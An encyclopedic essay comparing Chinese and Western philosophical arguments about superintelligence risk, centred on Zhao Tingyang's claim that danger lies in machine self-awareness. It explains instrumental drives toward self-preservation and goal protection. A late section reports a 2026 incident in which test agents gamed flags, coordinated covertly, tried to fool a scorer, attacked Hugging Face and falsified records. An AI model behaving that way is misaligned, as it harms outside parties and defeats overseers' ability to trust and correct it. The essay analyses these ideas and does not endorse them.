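# Chinese philosophical arguments about superintelligence risk and their relation to Western ones

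## The writers, their traditions and the Western arguments they met

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and computer scientists writing in English have argued for decades that such a machine could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since the mid-2010s, writers in China have produced a second literature on the subject. They ask whether a machine could become aware of itself, whether it would then endanger people, whether anyone should build it, and whether humans could live alongside it. They draw on Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Marxist thought, but they also read Western books, so it is often hard to tell where their reasoning comes from.

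One paragraph of *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an argument is Chinese. It begins with a comparison between humans and gorillas by Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who long worked at Oxford, then turns to a teaching about good and evil by Wang Yangming, a Confucian of the Ming dynasty, and finally to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". To decide whether the argument is Chinese, a reader has to work out which of the three it depends on.

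### The writers and two academies

The two central figures work at institutions with nearly the same name. Zhao Tingyang is a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (中国社会科学院), and Zeng Yi is an AI researcher at the older Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院). According to its *Who We Are*, the Chinese Academy of Sciences was founded in 1949 and has more than 100 research institutes, in nearly all fields of the natural sciences. According to the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Milestones*, the Academy of Sciences also had a Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences from 1955, which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences replaced in 1977. The two academies still overlap a little, since Zhao's 2019 article on self-aware machines appeared in a journal of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

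Zhao became known in political philosophy for a theory of world order based on the classical idea of tianxia, "all under heaven". In his 2019 article *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, he argued that the danger of AI lies in self-awareness, not ability. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, introduced him to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the article. Zhao published a short book on the subject in 2022, which Zhou reviewed in English in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

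Zeng holds a chair at the Institute of Automation and is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He is the author of the proposal for co-alignment, by which humans and advanced AI would both adjust their values. (The Zhao who signs second on his 2025 paper is Feifei Zhao, a colleague at his institute, and not the philosopher.)

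Three other scientists come up often. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate non-profit laboratory. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped start AI research there in 1978. All three have spoken publicly about risk. A blog essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, cautions that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, though they have a good deal of room where the leadership has not settled its view. These scientists made most of their statements in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to impress foreigners.

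Among the philosophers, Han Shuifa of Peking University writes as a humanist and Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University writes on the ethics of technology. Gan Chunsong and Li Chenyang argue from Confucian positions, Gai Fei and Robin Wang from Daoist ones, and Liu Fenghe from a Buddhist one. Yuan Wei is a Marxist. Writers on AI also use the novelist Liu Cixin's idea of a "dark forest", where civilizations that cannot verify each other's intentions hide or strike first.

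### Four Western arguments

The oldest of the arguments these writers met came from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later talk of a "singularity" to his paper. The argument holds only if improvements do not become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Good was hopeful. His first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent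 machine." He thought it would be the last invention people need make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's proviso raises the question of what goals such a machine would have. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answered with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which serves one end as well as another. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom gives two replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a machine that discovered a moral truth would still need a desire to act on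 it. If Hume was wrong, a machine could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral truths. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not show that any machine people actually build will have a harmful goal, though Bostrom adds that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

The third argument concerns why a harmless-looking goal might still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their makers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom adopted the idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. His example is filing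 a tax return, which nobody has a drive to do but which serves almost any plan a person may have.

An agent with a future goal is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists to work on it. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on existence as such. By the same logic, it has a reason to resist changes to its goals, since an agent with new goals would stop working for the old ones. Bostrom thinks the reason to protect its goals is more basic for software, which can copy itself and need not preserve a particular body. He also allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises.

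The last of the four is the problem of controlling something more capable than oneself. Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. The comparison doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be hostile, since people protect some gorillas. Engineers describe the problem as one of alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct agree with what humans intend or value. The usual method is to have people rate a system's answers and to train the system towards the answers they rate highly. Zeng and colleagues point out that this fails once the raters can no longer judge the answers. Researchers have tried letting a weak model supervise a strong one, and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 drew out much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng's team doubts that the method would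 work on a superintelligence, since a strong system could learn to deceive a weak supervisor.

Consciousness plays no part in any of these arguments. Bostrom expressly allows for a system so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs or desires. Several Chinese authors start from different premises. In their 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which mentions only cognitive performance. But in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator the following February, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng described superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness. The two definitions lead to different worries, because under the first a system can be dangerous without being conscious.

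### Four Chinese resources

In Confucian thought, relationships make the person. A child is born a daughter or son, in a line of ancestors and descendants, and acquires duties with each role. Family ethics extends to society and government, with obligations becoming less intense as relationships become more distant. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, distinguished affection for one's kin, humaneness towards people in general, and care for things (亲亲仁民爱物). In the eleventh century, Zhang Zai called heaven his father, earth his mother, other people his brothers and all other things his companions. Someone applying these ideas to a machine would consider its relationships and what each side owes the other, rather than what goes on inside it. The ideas do not settle whether a machine is a thing, a companion, or something that can hold a role.

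The Daoist term 自然 (*ziran*), which modern Chinese uses for "nature", literally means "so of itself". The Dao is the course that things follow when nobody forces them, and the wise person acts in line with it. Humans have no special rank in it, and the philosopher Zhuangzi held that he and all things are one. These ideas lead fairly directly to a suspicion of disruptive technology. But Daoism is also a religion, with practices aimed at immortality and a heaven full of immortals, and a believer may see a superhuman machine as one more exalted being. A writer who appeals to "Daoism" has to specify whether they mean the philosophy or the religion, because the two can lead to opposite advice.

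Buddhist ethics covers all sentient beings, meaning everything that can suffer. In Buddhist doctrine, the same stream of life is reborn in human, animal and other forms, so species has little moral weight. In the Mahayana, the branch of Buddhism dominant in China, the ideal figure is the bodhisattva, who postpones final release to free every other being from suffering. This compassion would extend to a machine if it could suffer; otherwise, only the machine's effects on beings that can suffer would matter. Western utilitarians extended moral concern to animals on much the same ground, without any doctrine of rebirth, so a Buddhist conclusion about machines may have a Western counterpart.

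None of these three traditions places humans above everything else in the universe, but that is weak evidence that Chinese thinkers are calmer about superintelligence. Zhao and the Confucian Gan are among the most alarmed writers on the subject in either language.

Unlike the other three traditions, Marxism is the official philosophy of the state. Universities require all students to study it and have whole schools devoted to it. *A new form of human intelligent civilization* (Zhao and Mi, 2025) comes from one such school, at a university of electronics in Chengdu. The journal that printed Zhao Tingyang's article, *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, shares its name with a work by Friedrich Engels. Two Marxist ideas matter for AI. Historical materialism is the view that the way a society organizes production shapes the rest of its life. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve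 Human Beings?*, applies it to argue that the risks of AI lie in how a society uses the machines. Alienation is Marx's term for the condition in which people's work and its products confront them as a foreign power.

### From AlphaGo to 2026

In an early article on a machine "superbrain", published in 2015, Huang Tiejun found no fundamental barrier to building one and predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Wide discussion began in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The game has a place in Chinese culture that chess has never had in Europe. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by three games to none.

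Many of the first essays that followed were sceptical. In June 2016 人民论坛网's *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* (How "Strong AI" Will Change the World) classed AlphaGo as a tool that might fail as aircraft, dams and nuclear plants do. At a public debate in Shanghai in July 2017, printed in the newspaper Wenhui Bao as *人工智能* (文汇报 2017), Yu Hai said that Ke Jie's defeat had set many people worrying about human dignity. He compared it to the earlier blows to human pride from Copernicus, Marx and Freud. Freud's own list has Darwin where Yu put Marx. An engineer asked Yu about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted in Beijing that month that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. Yu replied, in a further part of the discussion (文汇报 2017), that the prediction assumes such beings would be conscious.

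Longer philosophical work came next. The China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American foundation, brought philosophers and AI scientists together from late 2017 and published their essays in Chinese in February 2020. Zhao's essays date from the same years. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (Humanism in the Age of AI), Han Shuifa named domination, enslavement and extermination as risks that a superintelligence would bring (韩, 2019).

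OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought officials and policy researchers into the discussion, though the texts that Arcesati and Creemers examined in *Chinese Assessments of AI* were about content control, economic growth and rivalry with the United States. Huang signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, the philosophers Wang and Ma responded to ChatGPT by asking whether humans and AI could share one society.

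Since 2025 the debate has addressed superintelligence directly, and its Western sources have extended beyond Bostrom to include Kant and Peter Sloterdijk. Zeng's co-alignment paper and a first report on superintelligence from Yang Qingfeng's group at Fudan both appeared in April 2025. Yang then surveyed the proposed responses in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) and argued in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) that superintelligence would break with earlier AI, not merely extend it. At a Fudan University forum, Sven Bernecker, a philosopher at Cologne, approached machine autonomy through Kant. In October 2025 an international statement called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Zeng began with that statement in a February 2026 interview and favoured going slower. In June 2026 Yang, Chen and colleagues proposed ethical contracts between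 humans and machines in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. They cite Zhao Tingyang, but their account of risk is based on the theory of Sloterdijk, a German philosopher.

### Four verdicts and a test

A Chinese author's argument about superintelligence may be one of four kinds. A borrowed argument takes its premises and steps from Western writing. An argument borrowed with Chinese ornament does the same but adds classical quotations or terms that don't affect the reasoning. A separately reached argument arrives at a conclusion that Western writers also hold, by reasoning that doesn't derive from theirs. An argument built on Chinese premises depends on at least one premise from Chinese thought.

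The dependence test helps to tell ornament from foundation. It consists in removing a premise, such as a classical quotation, and asking whether the conclusion still follows. Take an invented argument of two lines:

Water can carry a boat or sink it. A machine that plans better than its makers could escape their control, so they should build it slowly.

The first line is an old saying from the Confucian *Xunzi*, in which the boat is the ruler and the water is the people. The second line supports its conclusion just as well without it, so the argument is borrowed, with Chinese ornament. An argument that a machine must never govern people because it has never been anyone's child would be different, because it would need the Confucian premise that people learn to govern by first being sons and daughters.

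The style of a sentence doesn't show which tradition it comes from. Huang closed his 2015 article with a Classical Chinese version of Alan Turing's line about seeing only a short way ahead and finding plenty there to do.

The test cannot show whether an author borrowed an argument or reached it independently, because the premises may be identical in both cases. Settling that requires dates, citations and some knowledge of what the author had read. A premise can also be indispensable to an argument without being exclusively Chinese, as with the Buddhist concern for whatever can suffer. Marxist premises are hard to classify because they originated in Germany but have been part of Chinese thought for a century. An argument based on alienation, for example, may draw on neither Bostrom nor Confucius.

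## Zhao Tingyang's argument that the danger lies in self-awareness

The Western arguments leave consciousness out, and Zhao Tingyang puts it at the centre. In his 2019 article, Zhao argued for this in four steps:

1. The danger of AI comes from self-awareness and not from capacity.
2. A system that could reflect on itself would know how to remake itself with new rules, and would then be a challenge to humanity.
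3. If it also invented a general language of its own, equal in power to human natural language, it could do anything it wanted.
4. It would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on these.

Zhao defines self-awareness by two functions rather than by a feeling of being alive. Qin Zizhong (2022) quotes them in *人工智能的心智及其限度* (The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits). A conscious being must be able to express anything, so that everything in the world can become an object of its thought. It must also be able to treat its own thinking as such an object, so that it can examine the rules by which it thinks and find out what they allow and exclude. Zhao's argument involves a language because he holds that the whole secret of human self-awareness shows up in the ability to use language.

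A machine that can change its rules still needs a reason to change them. According to Zhou's review of the 2022 book, Zhao expects a self-aware machine to rewrite its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs or its greatest benefit. The step about human desires supplies one source for those needs, and the argument is most coherent with that step included. Reflection then frees the machine from its rules, language lets it replace them, and human desires give it something to want. Yet Zhao counts a self-aware machine as a challenge even before it learns anything from people. He must therefore think that it would have needs of its own, and a theory that traces all hostility to human desires cannot explain why those needs would make it hostile.

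### Turing machines and "super Turing machines"

Zhao thinks existing AI is not self-aware because it is still a Turing machine. According to Zhou, he holds that such a machine lacks subjecthood, the status of something that acts and sets aims for itself, and cannot deal effectively with self-reference or infinity. A "super Turing machine" would have subjecthood and free will and could modify its own programs. Zhao also lists "Godel" among the keywords of his 2019 article. His usage departs from the exact definitions that Turing's and Gödel's concepts have in mathematics.

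Self-reference as such is no obstacle to a Turing machine, the model of computation Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Any ordinary computer program is equivalent to some Turing machine. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine, and the description can be the universal machine's own. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, which implies that a programmer can write a program that obtains its own complete text and computes with it.

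Infinity is not much of an obstacle for machines either. Neither a machine nor a mathematician can finish an infinite number of steps, but a short program can list prime numbers without running out, and a computer can check a proof that there are infinitely many.

Turing machines do have limits, and Turing used self-reference to prove the best-known one. Suppose a program H could correctly predict, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when it runs on its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that p stops, and stops if H predicts that p runs forever. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

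Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. It says that any consistent system of axioms that a program can list, and that contains enough arithmetic, leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable. Neither theorem shows that humans can do what the machine or the system cannot, and neither concerns awareness.

In computability theory, "super-Turing" describes a hypothetical device that can compute something no Turing machine can, such as whether any given program will stop. Nobody knows how to build one. Zhao instead uses "super Turing machine" for a machine that judges and changes its own rules. A program that rewrites its own code still computes nothing beyond the reach of a Turing machine, because a universal Turing machine can simulate it, including the rewriting. A machine could therefore cross Zhao's line and still be a Turing machine, so his mathematical vocabulary is no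 reason to assume that an ordinary computer will stay on the safe side.

The distinction holds up better as philosophy. A chess program could contain a full copy of its own code and never consider whether winning is worth the trouble, whereas a bored child soon does and suggests a different game. Zhao can draw this distinction without Turing or Gödel, so by the dependence test their two Western theorems are ornamental.

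### A machine that keeps its goal and a machine that questions it

Bostrom would accept the part of Zhao's opening claim that says capacity alone harms nobody. Bostrom's own argument also requires a goal, but nothing further. If his sand-counting machine planned far better than people do, it might seize resources that they need, or disable anyone who tried to switch it off, without ever asking whether sand is worth counting. If such a machine is possible, danger does not require self-awareness, and Zhao's opening claim is false as a general statement.

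Zhao could object that the sand counter is not a superintelligence in his sense, but that would not make it any safer. According to Zhou, Zhao reserves "Super Artificial Intelligence" for a machine that both surpasses general AI and is conscious of itself.

Zhao differs more fundamentally from Omohundro and Bostrom on self-modification. They expect an advanced system to improve its methods while protecting its final goal, whereas the machine Zhao describes might change anything about itself, including its purpose. Omohundro, too, expected advanced systems to redesign themselves. To do that well, a system needs a detailed model of its own workings, which is already some of what Zhao calls reflection.

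If Bostrom is right, a machine would usually guard whatever goal it was given, good or bad, so a badly chosen one may stay in place forever. Zhao's view leads to the opposite fear, that even a well-chosen goal may not last, because the machine could reconsider it.

Whether Zhao or Bostrom is right depends on how a reflective machine would judge its own goals. If it judges every change by the goal it already has, it will nearly always keep that goal. People often don't work like this. They lose interest in an ambition or convert to a religion, partly because they have many conflicting desires and none consistently overrides the rest. Zhao takes human self-awareness as his model, while Bostrom's argument is clearest for an agent with one settled goal. Nobody has shown which a superintelligence would resemble, so Zhao has identified a real possibility that Bostrom's argument makes easy to overlook.

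The step about language has no close counterpart in Bostrom or Omohundro. According to Zhou's summary of the book, Zhao says that a machine with a universal language could use it to reinterpret, reconstruct and redefine all program systems. In one sense computers have had such a language for decades, because any general-purpose programming language can express any program. Zhao presumably means a language for discussing what a program is for as well as what it does. Human language already serves that purpose, so the machine would not have to invent one. If machines used a private language, people might be unable to read what they wrote, but the rest of the argument does not require one.

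### Human values as the source of hostility

The last step of Zhao's argument conflicts with the usual aim of alignment. He fears that a machine's goals might be too similar to human ones, whereas Bostrom feared that they might be too different. People have gone to war over land, honour and religion, and a machine that learned to value the same things would have the same reasons to fight.

Zhao assumes that all hostility is based on human desires and values. This is somewhat plausible if hostility means wishing someone harm, though animals also fight over food and territory. But it is false if hostility includes every conflict in which someone gets hurt, because the sand counter might take what people need to live without wishing them harm. Keeping human values out of machines would therefore remove one source of danger but not this one.

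Keeping human values out of a machine might even make it more dangerous, because those values include reasons not to hurt people. A machine that learned envy from people could also learn pity. Zhao concludes that such a machine would be the most dangerous of all, but that follows only if the harmful part of what it learned would outweigh the protective part. Human history doesn't obviously support that assumption. People have fought many wars, but they have spent most of their time not fighting, usually because of other things they value.

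The word "learn" is also ambiguous. A police negotiator learns what a kidnapper wants without coming to want it. Much alignment work needs only this kind of learning, in which a system finds out what people value and acts accordingly. The danger Zhao describes arises when a system comes to want for itself what people want for themselves, such as safety, status or power. His objection would not apply to a training method that taught a system what people want without making it want the same things. It is an open question whether present methods do this, because language models learn from texts in which people both describe their desires and act on them. Zeng Yi's view is nearly the opposite of Zhao's, since he hopes that a sense of self will help machines empathise with people.

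If the argument has a Chinese premise, it is most likely here. The Confucian Xunzi taught in the third century BC that people are born with desires, that desires without limits lead to conflict, and that conflict leads to disorder. But Thomas Hobbes also derived conflict from human desires, in seventeenth-century England, and Zhao's conclusion follows equally well from either. No other step depends on a classical source. Zhao is very unlikely to have borrowed the argument from Bostrom, since he denies that the danger lies in capacity. Both conclude that a superintelligence could endanger humanity, but Zhao reaches that conclusion by separate reasoning, mostly in the vocabulary of Western logic and philosophy of mind.

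### Qin Zizhong's criticism and his test

If the danger begins with self-awareness, people need a way to tell when a machine has it. Qin, who teaches in the school of Marxism at Hainan University, broadly accepts Zhao's definition but objects that it covers only human self-awareness. Zhao did not show how a machine could become self-aware or offer a test for it, and Qin tries to do both.

Qin first relaxes the condition on language, arguing that a machine may not need to express everything, only enough things, and that computer languages already allow this. He thinks the remaining condition, reflection, could develop if programmers fixed some of a machine's goals and let it revise others as it learned. He calls this unsupervised learning, but computer scientists normally use that term for learning from unlabelled data. What he describes is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system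 learns from the results of its actions. Suppose such a machine has two routes to its goal, one of which carries a 50% risk of losing an arm. If it chooses the other route of its own accord, Qin says, its choice is functionally close to the basic judgement of a self-aware person.

Qin rejects Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a questioner takes it for a human being, because the test encourages tricks and cannot reveal whether the machine is aware of itself. He instead tests how a machine ranks what it values, both in its task and in itself. He takes two conditions on the ranking from the economist Kenneth Arrow. For any two options, the machine must rank one at least as high as the other. And if it ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it must rank x at least as high as z. The machine must also distinguish itself from its task, choose a satisfactory course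 of action when the two conflict, and cope with surprises. It passes if an independent judge can hardly ever tell its work from that of an ordinary person.

Qin illustrates the test with an imaginary robot forest ranger, Azhi, built on the principles of AlphaGo. Each action has a value for the task, from 0 to 10, and a value for the robot, from −10 to 0, where 0 means no damage. Azhi makes two choices in a row, and the first determines the options for the second.

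| Choice | Action | Value for the task | Value for the robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | −10 (program damaged) | 0 |
| First | 2 | 6 | −1 (lower efficiency) | 5 |
| First | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2-1, after action 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 3-1, after action 3 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Second | 4-1, after action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Azhi always takes action 1, it destroys itself for the task, and Qin classes it as lacking self-awareness. He rules out action 4-1 because people have no use for a robot that only protects itself, and he concedes that this reason has nothing to do with whether the robot is self-aware. The two remaining second choices have the same total. If Azhi has learned through its own training to prefer 2-1, which spares its hardware, Qin concludes that it is, at least functionally, aware of preserving its own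 value. He adds that two choices only illustrate the idea and that a real test might need more.

The test detects self-preservation rather than the self-awareness Zhao was writing about, so his argument still lacks a test. A robot could weigh damage to its arm against the number of trees saved without examining the rules it uses to weigh them. In Qin's set-up, the designers even supply an initial ranking of the robot's program, body and arms. By Omohundro's reasoning, a robot that cared only about trees would still look after its hardware if it expected another fire tomorrow. The test also gives the wrong result for some people, since a firefighter who always put the rescue before her own safety would fail it despite clearly being self-aware.

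Qin does fill another gap in Zhao's argument, perhaps unintentionally, by giving the self-aware machine a motive before it learns any human values. He thinks a silicon machine would not have human emotions, but that a self-aware one might develop what he calls self-adaptive reactions (自适反应) when it overheats, faces damage or falls behind with its task. These reactions might burden or injure the people around it. The harm would then come from the machine's own needs, so accepting this account would mean giving up Zhao's claim that all hostility is based on human values.

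Qin is cautiously optimistic. He argues from Gödel's theorem that AI, as a formal system, cannot match the complexity that evolution has given human beings, and so will remain below them in overall ability. The theorem doesn't support this, because it gives no reason to think that people can prove every truth a formal system misses, and it has no bearing on whether a machine can plan better than a person. Qin also expected a system that combined several skills to be weaker at each than a specialised system. General-purpose language models have since displaced specialised programs in translation and many other tasks, which counts against this prediction.

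### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of Zhao's opening claim because outside investigators could read much of what the agents wrote while working. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They used AI tools for much of the reading and describe those tools as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the outline.

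On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. It proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some that were looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

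Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag that an agent had obtained by other means. They then put much of their effort into fooling the scorer or hiding evidence from it. By 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, although The Decoder had described their aim as stealing solutions.

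METR writes of the agents' beliefs and motives, but these terms are shorthand for patterns in the agents' actions and written reasoning, and they leave open whether any agent was self-aware. A simpler explanation is that the agents had the goal of getting a passing score and enough skill to pursue it in ways that nobody wanted. A reader replying to an investigator's post about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents also kept their goal throughout. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it lay outside their assigned tasks. This combination of a fixed goal and inventive methods fits Bostrom's account better than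 Zhao's.

Zhao could reasonably reply that he was writing about a challenge to humanity, and that the break-in was not one. Agents that pursue a high score are dangerous in the way a badly built dam is. Engineers can look for the fault and repair it, for instance by removing the impossible tasks. If a machine decided for itself what was worth pursuing, there would be no fault to repair. Zhao might add that the agents had moved partly toward this. They set up their own rules for working together, with commands such as HOLD and VETO, and some put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. They also tampered with the records of their own conduct. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

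This reply defends a narrower claim than the one Zhao made in 2019. He argued that the danger lies in self-awareness, while the reply says only that the worst danger does. The reply also assumes that people can stop a system that never questions its goal, and the incident gives little reason to think they can. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at the same time. The agents' rules and sacrifices all served to beat the scorer. The agents invented new ways of cooperating towards that goal, but METR's account gives no sign that they considered a different one.

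The incident provides less evidence about Zhao's last step. The agents presumably learned much of their ability to form alliances and deceive an examiner from human writing, as he would expect. But at least one agent declined to take part after judging the activity malicious, and it presumably learned that from human writing too. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. If investigators traced the conduct to rivalry or ambition picked up from human texts, that would be some evidence for Zhao's view. Human values would have little to do with it if the cause turned out to be training that rewards high scores.

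### Zhao's essays since ChatGPT

Zhao has republished his 2019 argument since ChatGPT appeared. *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao, 2027), the English edition of his 2022 book, includes the essay on self-awareness as its third chapter. It is one of six essays under the heading "Before ChatGPT", next to one on AI as an "upgrade of existence". Three more essays, under "The ChatGPT Era", discuss the problems about knowledge that AI returns to humanity, the self-reflexivity of consciousness, and a new enlightenment based on what Zhao calls verb-based thinking.

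Zhao still writes about reflection, but his emphasis has moved. Several of his older titles concern existence and the limits of the future, while the later ones are mostly about knowing and thinking. His essay on self-reflexivity is subtitled "Knower and Maker", which pairs the ability to know with the ability to make, much as his 2019 argument paired a machine's understanding of its rules with the power to replace them. The book's title also changed, from a reference to a myth or an elegy in the Chinese edition to a reference to a future with two kinds of subject in the English one.

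ChatGPT and its successors also do not quite follow the order of Zhao's steps. In 2019 he started from a machine that could reflect on itself, then gave it a language, and turned to human desires last. Language models started with human language and an enormous record of human desires, emotions and values. Nobody has shown that they can reflect on their own rules as a whole and replace them. If a later model became able to do this, it would already have absorbed the material Zhao considers most dangerous.

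## Whether superintelligence would be a new kind of being

If a model came to examine and replace its own rules, people might hesitate to keep calling it a machine. Many Chinese philosophers think they should settle what such a thing would be before asking how to make it safe. Ontology is the study of what kinds of thing exist and in what way. Writers who call superintelligence an ontological problem mean that it would add a new kind of thing to the world and change the position of human beings.

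The question became popular after ChatGPT's release. In "诸神之战" ("War of the Gods", 2023), the Fudan philosopher Wang Jinlin asked whether ChatGPT was a new tool or a new being. Henry Kissinger and his co-authors wanted to keep machines as objects subordinate to people, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought chatbots were at most very interesting tools. In "后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问" ("The Arrival of Post-Anthropocene Civilization and ChatGPT's Ultimate Question", 2023), Wang Jinlin's colleague Wang Xingfu asked whether an AI with human-like consciousness, but without human limits of memory and stamina, would push humanity off its "throne".

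Some philosophers find this kind of question unhelpful. In *哲学 AI* (Philosophical AI), Sun Xiangchen, Jia and Zhang (2026) criticize a "negative" philosophy of AI that only tries to set up an "ontological isolation" between humans and machines. They want philosophers to supply concepts that AI developers can use.

### Zhao on de-existence and the upgrade of existence

According to Zhou, Zhao's 2022 book begins with a "novel ontological event", in which people face something whose existence could end their own. Zhou translates Zhao's name for this problem as "de-existence", though "anti-existence" would also work. Yang and colleagues cite Zhao's definition of an ontological event as one that starts a new problem and gives human life and thought a new origin. In 2023 Zhao revised the definition to cover any event large enough to change the structure of a civilization and the way people exist.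 The invention of a technology, an institution or a belief can qualify.

Zhao has a closely related idea, the "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级). According to Yang, an invention upgrades existence when it opens up a new possible life and defines a new possible world. Farming and writing presumably did both, so an upgrade isn't dangerous in itself. To argue that an upgrade is a threat, Zhao needs to add that humans would lose their place as the only subjects, or that they might cease to exist.

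Machines could become subjects and still leave people alone, and a catastrophe does not require a new subject. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity, although nobody thinks a warhead is a subject. Zhao could reply that a warhead needs someone to launch it, whereas a superintelligence could act on its own. The difference is real, but Bostrom's sand-counting AI would also act on its own, and it is not a subject in Zhao's sense.

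Zhou explains that the "myth" in the book's title is the arrival of a superintelligence that upsets human subjecthood, and the "elegy" is for the people it displaces. Han Shuifa agrees that AI challenges the sole supremacy of the human intellect and that technology is changing human nature, but he remains hopeful because people improve their own intellectual abilities as they build AI. He thinks they must now consciously promote their own evolution.

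### Yang's three breaks

For some years, Yang Qingfeng had been moving away from the idea of AI as a tool. In *Augmented Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that seeing machines as assistants to people still treats them as tools, and he contrasted this view with a deeper symbiosis between different species. His fullest statement is the article in *Social Sciences in China* whose English summary is titled *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025).

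Yang attacks the view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence lie on one continuous line. He finds four ideas in this view: the types of AI develop out of one another; machines first imitate people, then match them, then surpass them; engineers approach general intelligence as if climbing a ladder, with programmable computers near the bottom and instruction-tuned language models near the top; and superintelligence is the last stage. He thinks this continuity comes partly from how people tell the history of AI. He compares AI's actual development to a cracked rock that has not yet split.

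Yang locates the technical break in the change from tool to agent. His main evidence is RT-2, a robot-control model that DeepMind trained on robot movements and on image and language tasks from the internet. The robot could then follow commands that its robot training data had not covered, such as placing an object on a particular number, and could work out which object would serve as a makeshift hammer. Yang sees a degree of subjecthood here, but a person still chose the task, and the robot only worked out how to do it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following year would have been a better example, since they picked a target nobody had given them.

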